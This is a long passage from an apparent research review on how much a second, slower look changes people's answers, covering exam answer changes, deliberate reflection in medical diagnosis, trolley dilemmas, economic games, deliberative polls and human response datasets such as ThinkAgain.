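The result counts against a prominent theory of political reasoning, that people use deliberation to defend their side. If participants had done this, a second look should have made them more willing to believe headlines that suited their party and less willing to believe the others. Instead, they favoured headlines that suited their party by about the same amount in both answers. However, the experiment tested quite a mild version of the problem. Belief in false headlines was low to begin with, so most of these headlines probably weren't counterintuitive for the group as a whole, and reflection mainly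 helped the minority who initially believed them.

Researchers have also used the two-response design for moral and social choices, but without an answer key they can count only changes, not corrections.

### Changed answers in examinations

Students taking an exam have more to lose by leaving a wrong answer alone than participants in an online experiment do, and they can choose which answers to reconsider. For *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* (2005), by Kruger, Wirtz and Miller, coders searched the midterm exams of 1,561 psychology students for signs of changed answers. Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues report in an essay about the research that, of 3,291 changes, 51 percent went from wrong to right, 25 percent from right to wrong, and 23 percent from one wrong answer to another.

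Changing answers helped more often than it hurt on other exams too. Procop, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology program directors beliefs on changing answers and literature review*, cite a meta-analysis of 75 studies in which 57 percent of changes corrected an error and 21 percent introduced one. But in the medical licensing exam that Ouyang and colleagues analysed, the figures work out at about 42 and 29 percent. Ouyang and colleagues knew of only one published study that found changing answers harmful, and its authors had retracted that result because of an error in the analysis.

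These percentages cover only the few answers that people chose to revisit and then changed, presumably because they had doubts. So they show that acting on a doubt tends to help, but they don't measure how many errors people never doubted.

Procop and colleagues describe a study by Best in which students at every level changed more answers to difficult questions than to easy ones. Stronger and average students tended to correct more errors on the difficult questions, while the weakest corrected more on the easy ones. This roughly fits Evans and colleagues' expectation that thinking longer matters most on questions that are moderately difficult for the person answering. In the licensing exam, high scorers corrected 1.58 errors for each one they introduced, while those who failed corrected 1.28 and made more changes from one wrong answer to another.

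The time people spend on a change may be a weaker guide to its value. Procop and colleagues also describe an anatomy course in which students took 45 seconds on average to correct an error with a single change, but about two minutes to introduce one. In Ouyang and colleagues' far larger group of examinees, the averages were 44 and 46 seconds after adjustment for ability and difficulty, so long hesitation would have done little to help them recognize a bad change.

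### Whether the first answer anchors the second

Some of the agreement between first and second answers may come from people's tendency to stand by what they have already said. Wirtz and colleagues report that about three in four students expect changing answers to lower their scores. They attribute this to regret, because students in their research thought it more foolish to abandon a right answer than to keep a wrong one, although both lose the same mark. In one experiment, people working on hard questions from university admission tests could select two answers when unsure and say which had been their first instinct. They were wrong more often when they stuck with that instinct than when they switched, but they later remembered sticking as the better policy.

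People may also prefer to decide only once. *Pre-crastination and path planning* describes experiments by Rosenbaum and colleagues in which participants made a yes-or-no judgment twice in a row, knowing that only the second counted. The second answer almost always matched the first and took much less time, which suggests that people decided at the start even though they gained nothing by it. A strict deadline makes it harder to do all the thinking in advance, but people may still treat the question as settled once they have answered it.

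The direct test is to have a separate group answer each question only once, with no time limit. If first answers act as anchors, this group should do better than the two-response group on its second answers. Beucler and colleagues recruited 50 people for such a comparison and found almost no difference. The one-answer group got 63.9 percent of questions right, and the two-response group got 64.9 percent right on its final answers. These figures combine distorted and ordinary questions, so there could still be a small anchoring effect on the distorted ones, but a large one is unlikely.

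Bago and colleagues found anchoring both with headlines that clashed with people's politics and with politically neutral headlines, which 623 people judged in a preliminary experiment. The one-answer group was better at telling true headlines from false ones, by 0.61 on the model's log-odds scale compared with hurried first answers and by 0.23 compared with the same people's second answers. Reflection after a hurried answer therefore closed only about three-fifths of the gap. The researchers found no sign of anchoring with headlines that suited people's politics, and they have no explanation for the difference.

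An effect of this size would change the laboratory figures but not their overall pattern. If anchoring also prevented two-fifths of the corrections that people would otherwise have made on misleading base-rate problems, then without it they would have corrected a wrong first answer in about 17 percent of trials instead of 10, and been wrong both times in about 50 percent instead of 57. Even that adjustment may be too large, because Bago and De Neys note that final accuracy in their experiments was generally in line with earlier studies in which people answered only once.

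## Thinking time and case difficulty in medical diagnosis

Doctors often think of a diagnosis soon after meeting a patient, and researchers have tested whether they do better when they reconsider it. Some of these experiments vary both the difficulty of the cases and the amount of reflection, so they bear directly on the clustering claim. Most use written descriptions of patients whose diagnosis the researchers know. For a considered judgment, a doctor usually spends longer on the same description, often with instructions on how to use the time, but gets no new information.

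### Structured reflection

The best-studied instructions are for a procedure called deliberate reflection. Mamede and Schmidt (2023), in *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning*, illustrate it with the case of a 48-year-old former smoker who suddenly develops a cough, breathlessness and a tight chest while climbing stairs. He has had two similar attacks in the past month, and each passed within hours.

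The doctor first reads the case and writes down a diagnosis, such as asthma. They then list the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the findings they would expect with asthma that the description doesn't mention. They make the same three lists for each alternative diagnosis they would consider. Finally, they rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose one. The table shows some of what one fourth-year medical student wrote.

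| Diagnosis | For | Against | Expected but missing | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Wheezing, attacks after exercise | Late onset, no allergies | Longer out-breaths | 1 |
| Blood clot in the lung | Breathlessness, tight chest | Clear X-ray | Coughing up blood | 2 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | Long history of smoking | Symptoms come and go | Constant cough | 3 |

In the puzzle experiments, extra time alone seldom led people to correct a wrong answer. This procedure makes doctors look for evidence against their first answer, which they might not do on their own.

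### Simple and complex cases

In *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008) gave 16 cases to 42 residents (doctors training in a specialty) at hospitals in northeastern Brazil. The residents diagnosed some cases by quick pattern recognition and others by structured reflection, using each method on both simple and complex cases. Doctors in earlier research had usually diagnosed the simple cases correctly, so the sorting of cases by difficulty did not depend on the residents' own answers.

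Reflection had no statistically significant effect across all cases, but it improved accuracy on the complex cases and made no difference on the simple ones. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of one factor (reflection) depends on another (case complexity). Suppose reflection raises accuracy from 40 to 52 percent on complex cases and leaves it at 90 percent on simple ones. The average effect is then 6 percentage points, and the interaction is the 12-point difference between the two effects.

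The test of the interaction, with 42 residents, gave F(1,41) = 4.48 (p ≈ 0.04), slightly above the threshold of about 4.08 for significance at the 5 percent level. If there were no real interaction, chance would produce one at least this large in about 1 in 25 such experiments. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about a twentieth of the estimated interaction to nearly twice the estimate. Even if the estimate were exactly right, an identical experiment would reach significance only slightly more than half the time.

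Reflection also couldn't improve accuracy much on the simple cases, because most quick diagnoses of them were already right. This is consistent with the clustering claim, which predicts few disagreements on easy items.

Mamede and Schmidt describe a later experiment that included medical students. Reflection raised residents' accuracy on complex cases by more than 35 percent and again made no difference on simple ones. When students reflected, they did better on simple cases but worse on complex ones than when they answered quickly. This partly fits Evans and colleagues' prediction that thinking helps most at moderate difficulty. But if the students had only been guessing on the complex cases, more thought should not have made them less accurate, so reflection must have led some of them away from right answers.

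Researchers can also turn an ordinary case into a counterintuitive one. In another experiment that Mamede and Schmidt describe, residents read a Wikipedia page about either Legionnaires' disease or Q fever in the morning. In the afternoon, they more often misdiagnosed other diseases whose symptoms resembled those of the disease they had read about. Structured reflection then brought their accuracy back to the level of residents who had not read about a similar disease. But such biases are not always easy to produce. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) found no significant bias when 117 residents saw correctly diagnosed cases before similar-looking cases with different diagnoses.

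### What a second look corrects

For *Think Twice* (2020), Mamede, Hautz and colleagues recruited 167 physicians who had registered for Switzerland's 2018 certification examination in internal medicine. The physicians gave a first diagnosis for each difficult case, then returned to the case and gave a final one. Their average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.22 to 0.26. This increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, but amounts to only about four more correct diagnoses per 100.

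If the scores are percentages of correct answers, physicians were wrong both times on at least 52 percent of cases, and on close to 74 percent if they rarely abandoned a correct answer. Most of their errors were therefore made both times. The study included no simple cases for comparison, so it can't show whether a second look helps more when a case is difficult.

Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, report an apparently much larger benefit. They gave 61 final-year medical students in Brazil 12 photographs of skin conditions to diagnose, with 30 seconds for each first diagnosis. One group then spent three and a half minutes on structured reflection, while the other searched a word puzzle for unrelated medical terms. The reflection group got 49.7 percent of its final diagnoses right, compared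 with 38.4 percent for the puzzle group.

However, the reflection group was already ahead on first diagnoses, by 46.0 to 40.5 percent. It then gained 3.8 points while the puzzle group lost 2.1, so the benefit of reflection was probably closer to 6 points than 11. The researchers had also assigned whole teaching groups, not individual students, to reflection or the puzzle, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

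Reflection did not improve the students' calibration, which is how well their confidence matched their accuracy. On the six pictures students found hardest, the reflection group was 59 percent confident on average but right only 23 percent of the time.

The reflection group's final lead over the puzzle group was larger on the six easier pictures (77 to 60 percent) than on the harder ones (23 to 17 percent). The easier pictures were not simple, since the puzzle group got 40 percent of them wrong. They may be closer to the moderately difficult items on which thinking should help most, so the apparent conflict with the 2008 experiment may not be real. The comparison is only suggestive, because Costa Filho and colleagues sorted the pictures by difficulty using the same students' answers.

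Reflection can also fail to improve diagnosis. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) had 186 students diagnose four cases each. One group gave only a first impression, while two others used structured reflection that asked for either two or six alternative diagnoses. The reflecting groups were right in 42 and 41 percent of cases, compared with 47 percent for first impressions, a difference that could be due to chance. While reflecting, students corrected 30 errors and introduced 40. That difference could easily be chance too, but it gives no sign of a benefit, even though the cases were difficult for these students.

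### Haste or missing knowledge

These mixed results are part of a dispute about why doctors make mistakes. Scott (2009), in *Errors in clinical reasoning*, argues that most reasoning errors happen because human thinking is fallible under complexity, uncertainty and time pressure, not because doctors lack knowledge. Supporters of this view can point to a review of 100 diagnostic errors, cited in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, that attributed only about 3 percent of them to missing knowledge.

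That figure is less decisive than it looks, because it is hard to tell afterwards why someone went wrong. In one of the reviewed errors, a doctor diagnosed sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in a patient with a bone marrow disorder and a high but stable white-cell count. The reviewers called this a reasoning flaw because the doctor had given the count too much weight. But a doctor might do that because they don't know how to interpret the count in a patient with this disorder.

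Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, tested whether haste causes such errors. They gave 20 cases to 204 residents at three Canadian medical schools. They told the 2010 group to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and the 2011 group to be careful, thorough and reflective. The quick group took 69 seconds per case and got 44.5 percent right. The careful group took 89 seconds and got 45.0 percent right. The cases were hard enough that both groups had plenty of room to improve.

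In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues treat knowledge as central to diagnostic skill. A doctor who doesn't know how a disease presents can't learn this by analyzing the case further. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019) disputes that missing knowledge is the main cause of errors, and emphasizes biases that come from past experience or the pressures of the moment.

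A doctor's second look at a case should often correct errors caused by haste, but errors caused by missing knowledge should remain. The Swiss results fit missing knowledge better, at least for difficult cases. Lambe and colleagues' results suggest that the missing knowledge may be quite subtle. Their students who reflected included the right diagnosis among their answers in about 70 percent of cases but chose it in only about 41 percent. So they often thought of the right disease and had time to consider it, but still judged another more likely.

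### Whether reflection must confront the evidence

Mamede and Schmidt (2017), in *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis*, reply that Norman and colleagues' careful group hardly reflected. The group spent only 20 seconds longer on each case, too little for a thorough review. Even in the drift model's simpler two-choice task, that much extra time would raise accuracy only from 70 to about 72 percent, a gain an experiment of this size could easily miss.

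Norman and colleagues also found that residents took 17 seconds longer on cases they got wrong. Staal, Alsma and colleagues found the same pattern within individuals, who averaged 115 seconds on correct diagnoses and 129 on wrong ones, so the pattern isn't only due to better doctors working faster. Harder cases take longer, as in the drift model, so slow errors don't show that extra time is useless. In a large certification examination that Mamede and Schmidt discuss, spending longer was associated with more correct answers on complex cases but, among weaker residents, with fewer on simple ones.

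Mamede and Schmidt argue that reflection works only if it makes doctors confront evidence in the case that conflicts with their first diagnosis. In one study they cite, physicians examined a simulated patient's heart and lungs, and checking their diagnosis afterward helped only if they could examine the simulator again. In another, physicians who rechecked their readings of heart tracings improved only when they had a checklist of features to look for.

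The Swiss study tested this idea more directly by giving its four groups different instructions for the second look. Scores rose by 0.02 among physicians with no special instructions, 0.07 among those who looked for evidence supporting their diagnosis, 0.04 among those who looked for evidence against it, and 0.06 among those who did both. The final scores did not differ significantly between the groups. Telling physicians to look for evidence against their diagnosis therefore had no clear advantage, though reviewing the evidence again may still matter, since all four groups returned to the case.

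Some studies may have found no benefit from reflection because of the procedure they used. In a study of almost 400 clinicians, Ilgen and colleagues found no benefit from asking participants to name three diagnoses and then list evidence for and against each. Mamede and Schmidt object that this procedure leaves clinicians little room to form new ideas from the case findings. This problem can't fully explain Lambe and colleagues' result, because their students started with a single diagnosis and reviewed the evidence for it before proposing others.

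Doctors also have to decide when to reconsider a diagnosis, and *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors* (Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues, 2015) left that decision to the participants. According to Mamede and Schmidt, participants revised only 8 percent of their diagnoses. The average score for the revised diagnoses rose from 0.64 to 0.90 out of 2, but the average for all diagnoses rose only from 1.20 to 1.22.

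### Pooled results and recent studies

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, find a modest benefit. *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* (Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth, 2019) estimates that guided reflection improves diagnosis by 0.38 standard deviations. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and colleagues, 2022) covers a broader set of reasoning aids and estimates an improvement of 0.20 standard deviations, excluding three studies that trained participants beforehand. If scores vary as much as they did in the skin-condition study, these effects would equal about 5 and 3 percentage points. The 2022 analysis identified no factor that produced larger gains, so it does not confirm that the benefit is concentrated in complex cases.

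General reminders and training have been less successful. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested SLOW, a mnemonic that prompts doctors to slow down and think about the case. They used cases designed to mislead doctors, where haste should do the most harm, but the mnemonic made no difference to accuracy, according to *Diagnostic Reboot*. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* (2022), general practice residents who had studied and explained structured reflection were no more accurate than a control group on new cases one to three weeks later.

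Time may matter more when doctors have to gather the evidence themselves. *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback* (2026) covers 12,400 simulated cases completed by 1,066 medical students, who misdiagnosed about a fifth. Students spent an average of 9.0 minutes on the patient's history in cases they got right and 6.2 minutes in cases they got wrong, the reverse of the pattern with written cases. This may be because more thorough students are better at diagnosis, but spending longer on the history can also turn up facts they would otherwise miss.

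Knowledge and reflection may both help with counterintuitive problems. Suppose that 1 percent of patients have a disease, and a test detects 90 percent of them but also gives a false alarm for 9 percent of healthy people. A patient who tests positive has only about a 9 percent chance of having the disease, because healthy people are so much more numerous, though the result may seem to make the disease very likely. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave participants eight such medical problems and asked how confident they were in each answer. Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection, the tendency to question a tempting first answer, were both associated with fewer confidently held mistakes. The study compared different people, so it doesn't show that making the same person think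 longer would reduce these mistakes.

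## Moral, social and political questions without an answer key

Researchers can mark a diagnosis right or wrong, but not an answer to whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five. They can still measure how often people change their minds on such questions, in which direction, and whether their views end up closer together.

The results can look quite different depending on which of these a study reports. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, gave 119 Japanese students the trolley dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. When students answered quickly, 52.9 percent favoured diverting the trolley. The figure fell to 43.7 percent after they had thought about it and 37.0 percent after a group discussion. Opinion moved steadily in one direction, but the students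 hardly came closer to agreement. The probability that two students picked at random would disagree, which is 2p(1 − p) if a share p favours diverting the trolley, fell only from 50 to 47 percent.

The totals also don't show how many students changed their minds. The first drop, from 63 students to 52, could mean that as few as 11 students changed sides or as many as 115, with nearly all of the changes cancelling out. To find out, researchers need both answers from each student.

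### Greene's theory of moral judgment

Most people would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but most would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it, though either act kills one person and saves five. The psychologist Joshua Greene explains this with a dual-process theory, in which quick emotional reactions favour moral rules such as the rule against killing (deontological answers), while slower reasoning favours the greater good (utilitarian answers). Pulling a lever provokes a weak emotional reaction, but pushing a man provokes a strong one that reasoning seldom overrides.

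The theory predicts that greater-good answers to dilemmas like the footbridge will take longer, and Greene and colleagues reported in 2001 that they did. But *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) describes a reanalysis in which the delay came from a few dilemmas where under 5 percent of people approved of the harmful act, and disappeared when those dilemmas were excluded. People may be slow to give any answer that is unusual for them or for the question.

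Baron and Gürçay (2017) dealt with this problem in *A Meta-Analysis of Response-Time Tests*, which covers 26 datasets. They estimated how inclined each person was to choose the greater good and how strongly each dilemma discouraged that choice. They then compared response times where the two balanced, making either answer equally likely. Both kinds of answer took about the same time there, although greater-good answers should have taken longer if they required people to correct a first reaction.

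Response times don't show what people would have said with more or less time, so other researchers have varied how much people can think. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 such studies with 14,003 participants. Some encouraged reflection with instructions or a delay, and others hindered it with deadlines, memory tasks or tiredness. On average, more reflection moved judgments towards the greater good by 0.06 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12). On a dilemma that splits people evenly, this would be a shift of 2 or 3 percentage points.

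Even this may be too high, because small studies with contrary results seem to be missing from the literature. One correction for the missing studies brought the effect to about zero, and another reversed it. Greene's supporters could cite the statistically significant effect of 0.11 in studies that confirmed their methods had affected people's thinking. A small average effect in Greene's direction is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely.

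Individual studies have produced conflicting results. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög and colleagues (2016) found no significant difference between answers given under time pressure and those given after a delay. *Mixed Evidence for a Dual-Process Theory of Ethical Cognition*, a set of lecture slides, lists one experiment in which time pressure produced more rule-based answers, another in which it did the opposite, and a third in which the predicted effect disappeared once the researchers allowed for a general preference for doing nothing. What people think about may matter too. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, people who considered the reasons for their choices gave more weight to moral rules.

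### First and last answers to the same dilemma

An average effect near zero could mean that hardly anyone changes their mind, or that many people do but in opposite directions. *The intuitive greater good* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) reports four studies of moral dilemmas using the two-response design, in which people give a hurried answer and then an unhurried one. According to Quinlan and Cohen, people chose the greater good both times in about 74 percent of cases and followed the moral rule both times in 10 percent. They switched from the rule to the greater good in 11 percent, which leaves about 5 percent for switches the other way.

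First and last answers matched about 84 percent of the time. Among people whose last answer favoured the greater good, about 87 percent had given that answer from the start. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people usually reach greater-good answers by correcting a first reaction.

The same figures partly support Greene, however. About half of the first answers that followed the rule changed on reflection, compared with about 6 percent of those that favoured the greater good. This could mean that reasoning weakens the pull of the rule, as Greene proposed. It could also mean that people who gave the less popular answer under pressure were less sure of it or had clicked by mistake. The changes brought people slightly closer to agreement. Two people picked at random would have disagreed about a third of the time at first and about a quarter at the end.

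Greene now accepts that neither kind of answer is reliably faster but still thinks that different processes produce them. One reason is that people with damage to a part of the brain involved in emotion choose the greater good much more often. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) also links greater-good answers to reasoning. But a link between how people reason and what they choose doesn't show that the same person would answer differently after more thought.

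Quinlan and Cohen object that an answer doesn't reveal the reasoning behind it. Someone might refuse to push the man out of respect for a rule, or might choose at random. Five professional philosophers examined a widely used set of dilemmas and judged that fewer than half involved a choice between the two moral theories. This is a serious problem for claims about which theory people follow. It matters less for counts of how often people change their answers, which don't depend on what the answers mean.

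### Selfish and prosocial choices

Economic games let researchers study choices with small but real consequences. *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices* (Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys, 2021) reports seven studies of about 750 people who played anonymously for money. In each game, players chose between earning more and a prosocial option, which meant giving up money to help someone else or to punish unfairness.

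In the dictator game, players divided 100 points with a stranger, choosing, for example, whether to keep 61 or 51. In the ultimatum game, they received an unfair offer and could accept it or reject it, and rejecting it left both players with nothing. In the public goods game, two players each had 100 points and could put them into a shared pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by between 1.2 and 1.9 and split it equally, so contributing lowered the player's own payoff but raised the pair's total.

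These studies also used the two-response design. Players had two to six seconds for their first choice, depending on the study, and in the last four studies they had to wait at least ten seconds before making their second. The table shows percentages of trials, calculated from the published counts.

| Study and game | Selfish twice | Prosocial twice | Selfish, then prosocial | Prosocial, then selfish | All changes |
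|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dictator | 43 | 40 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| 2. Ultimatum | 33 | 53 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 3. Public goods | 56 | 28 | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| 4. Dictator | 39 | 49 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| 5. Dictator | 51 | 31 | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| 6. Ultimatum | 48 | 38 | 11 | 3 | 15 |
| 7. Public goods | 48 | 27 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| All 5,081 trials | 45 | 38 | 9 | 8 | 17 |

Players had already made 85 percent of their final selfish choices and 81 percent of their final prosocial ones under the deadline. When they changed their choices, they moved in both directions about equally often, so the overall share of selfish choices barely changed, from 53.9 to 53.2 percent. Some researchers had argued that people are selfish by instinct and need reflection to be generous, and others had argued the reverse, but these results fit neither view.

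The direction of change depended on the game. In both public goods studies, more people turned selfish than prosocial after deliberating, which fits a theory that cooperation is a habit people abandon when they work out what it costs them. But the effect is small. A meta-analysis cited in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* found that limiting deliberation or encouraging intuition raised prosocial choices by an average of 3.1 percent.

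To check whether first choices anchored the final ones, Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys had separate groups play the first three games with only one, untimed choice. These groups' share of selfish choices was within about 7 percentage points of the share in the other players' final choices. This is weaker evidence against anchoring than it seems, because comparing totals would not reveal anchoring that prevented equal numbers of changes in both directions.

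Time pressure can matter more when people decide whether to punish someone. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, people played a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying a partner but both do better if they cooperate, and could then punish their partner. Under time pressure, they used punishment less often to enforce cooperation and were more inclined to punish regardless of what the partner had done. To decide whom to punish, people must keep track of what each player did, so a deadline may confuse them more than it would in a simple choice between two payoffs.

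### Changing one's mind and disagreeing with others

In both ultimatum studies, players changed their minds more often about unfair offers, which were contested, than about equal splits, which nearly everyone accepted. In the first study, players changed 14 percent of their answers to unfair offers. They accepted 95.3 percent of equal splits at first and 95.6 percent at the end, so at most 9 percent of those answers can have changed, even if no player rejected the same equal split twice. In the second study, the figures were 15 percent for unfair offers and at most 5 percent for equal splits.

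In this game, people changed their minds more often on the items that divided them. The other games also had control trials, but their answers were too mixed for the same calculation to show whether this was true there. In the first four studies, players rated the choices they later changed as about 9 points harder, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the choices they kept. Many of the changes may therefore come from people who were close to undecided.

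Players disagreed with each other much more often than they changed their own minds. In each of the seven studies, two randomly chosen players would have made different final choices about 45 to 50 percent of the time, while players changed their own choices 12 to 25 percent of the time. Comparing one player's first choice with another's final choice, instead of comparing two final choices, changes the disagreement rate by at most about 2 percentage points. If a researcher collected quick answers from one group and considered answers from another, people in the two groups would disagree nearly half the time, but almost none of that disagreement would be due to speed.

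Players also chose too consistently to be just guessing. On average, each person showed the same pattern, such as two selfish choices, on 72 to 83 percent of their trials, depending on the study. In the drift model, this consistency resembles a contested item rather than a hard one.

### Discussion and new information

In the dilemmas and games, people have all the relevant facts at the start, but on political questions they often know little about a policy and may learn something that changes their view. A deliberative poll surveys a broadly representative group of citizens before and after they learn about an issue and discuss it.

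In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend near Dallas at a deliberative poll called America in One Room. They received briefing papers with arguments for and against proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, foreign policy and the environment. They discussed these issues in small groups with moderators and questioned experts and politicians from both main parties. A control group of 844 people answered the same surveys but didn't attend, which helps separate the effects of the event from those of the news.

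*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals and felt less hostile towards each other. Republican support fell from about 80 to 40 percent for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the country legally. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from about 60 to 20 percent.

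These changes are far larger than the net shifts in the dilemmas and games. But a smaller gap between parties doesn't always mean people agree more. On the immigration proposal, Republicans began largely united and ended up divided. People who accept an invitation to spend a weekend discussing politics may also be unusually willing to change their minds.

The control group can't show which part of the weekend changed people's opinions, because participants received new information, more time to think and contact with political opponents at the same time. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, separated some of these influences in a deliberative poll around New Haven, Connecticut. Half of the participants discussed the expansion of a local airport and then the sharing of tax revenue between towns, and the other half discussed them in the opposite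 order. A survey between the two sessions could therefore compare attendees of the same event who had discussed a topic with those who had not yet discussed it.

Discussion had a slight effect on opinions about the airport, a prominent local issue, but a much larger one on revenue sharing, which few people had thought about. So people may change their minds most on unfamiliar questions, even when others are more bitterly contested. The experiment can't separate the effect of new information from the effect of more thought, because people learned new facts and arguments during the discussions. A cleaner test would give one group only the briefing papers, a second only extra time, and a third both.

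In Hashimoto and colleagues' experiment, students' support for diverting the trolley fell by about 7 percentage points after they talked, although there were no new facts to discover. Discussion can evidently shift opinion without them, perhaps because people hear new arguments or want to fit in. Some of the shift may also be due to the extra time to think, since every student thought alone before the discussion.

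### Whether a considered view has more authority

People tend to trust a view more if someone has thought it over. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, warns against taking this too far. De Neys rejects both premises of the argument that greater-good answers are correct because deliberation gives correct answers and favours the greater good. The two-response studies count against the claim that deliberation favours the greater good, and arithmetic provides a counterexample to the claim that it gives correct answers.

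In one experiment, people had to say whether calculations such as (32 − 8) / 4 left a remainder. They could work through the steps or use the shortcut that even numbers often leave no remainder when divided. On tests where the shortcut gave the right answer, people with lower cognitive capacity did better, because those with higher capacity more often chose the long method and made mistakes. Researchers could detect this because they knew the answers. If reflection makes a moral judgment worse, there may be no comparable way to find out.

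In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls proposed a way to assess moral views without an answer key. A person starts with moral judgments they are confident about, such as that slavery is wrong, and looks for general principles that explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, they revise whichever seems less secure. They continue until their principles and judgments fit together, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

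Suppose someone believes that we should always save the most lives, but also that pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong. They could give up the principle, decide that pushing is acceptable, or add an exception against using a person as a means of saving others. They would then test the revised view on new cases, such as a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five. In a broader version of the method, they would also consider rival moral theories and relevant facts, including how people form moral judgments.

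Rawls also used the term "considered judgments", but he meant judgments made in good conditions, for example when a person is calm and has nothing to gain. These judgments may be quick, so reflective equilibrium does not automatically favor slow answers over fast ones. A person may reasonably reject an elaborate argument because its conclusion is plainly wrong.

The case for giving considered views more authority is that reflection can expose contradictions and false assumptions, and that it produces reasons other people can challenge. For example, someone who opposes a policy because they have badly misjudged its cost has good reason to reconsider once they see the figures.

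The objection to trusting reflection is that people may use it to justify what they already feel. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral reasoning mostly works this way. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found an example among professional philosophers. The order in which they saw several moral cases influenced their judgments roughly as much as it influenced other people's, and it also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards. If they were adjusting their principles to fit their judgments, as reflective equilibrium recommends, they were fitting them to judgments that depended partly on the order of the cases. Critics such as the philosopher Richard Brandt have argued that beliefs don't become credible just because they fit together.

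Defenders can reply that the remedy is more reflection. A philosopher who learns that the order of cases affects judgments can reconsider them in a different order and place less trust in any judgment that changes. This is a good reply, but it defends a long process of testing and revision, which ten seconds of extra thought or even a weekend of discussion can only begin. Two careful people could also complete it and still disagree because they started with different convictions.

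The authority of a considered answer depends on what happened during the reflection. If someone changes their mind about a policy after learning that they had the cost wrong, the new view at least rests on better information. That isn't true if the person knows the same facts as before but now cares more about fairness than about cost.

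## Timed and untimed answers to the same questions

Two machine-learning datasets contain quick and slow responses to thousands of questions with reference answers, so researchers can look for disagreement question by question. One comes from ThinkAgain, a web app on which Evans and colleagues collected rough estimates and verdicts on political claims. The other, QuALITY, is a reading test. Their results seem to conflict. On ThinkAgain, slow answers differed from quick ones less than the researchers had hoped. In QuALITY, most hurried readers got about half of the questions wrong, while readers who took their time got nearly all of them right.

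### Estimates and political claims on ThinkAgain

In ThinkAgain's estimation questions, users judged whether one quantity was smaller than another. For example, is the weight in pounds of $600 worth of quarters, multiplied by the area of Canada in square miles, less than 328 million? Someone who knows that a quarter weighs about a fifth of an ounce can work out that 2,400 of them weigh 30 pounds. Canada covers nearly 4 million square miles, so the product is roughly 120 million and the answer is yes. Few people could do this in 15 seconds, but many could in four minutes.

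Users could not look anything up for these questions, but they could search the web for the political claims. The reference answers for those claims were the verdicts of professional fact-checkers at PolitiFact. Each user gave a probability three times in a row and could leave the earlier answer unchanged.

| | Estimation questions | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the quick answer | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
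| Further time | 60, then 180 seconds | 90, then 360 seconds |
| Judgments | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| Users | 619 | 594 |
| Different questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |

The average squared error was near zero on many questions, near 0.25 on others and higher still on some, so by the researchers' definitions the data included easy, difficult and counterintuitive questions.

Only about three people answered each estimation question, and about two responded to each political claim. If three people guess on a yes-or-no question, they will all be right or all be wrong a quarter of the time. A hard item can therefore look easy because everyone happened to guess right, or counterintuitive because everyone happened to guess wrong.

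Evans and colleagues concluded that their data made a poor testbed for predicting slow judgments, partly because quick and slow answers were too similar. Users often began at 50 percent and became more confident in one direction, but they seldom moved far from a confident first answer. Slow answers were more accurate on average, though by less than the researchers had expected.

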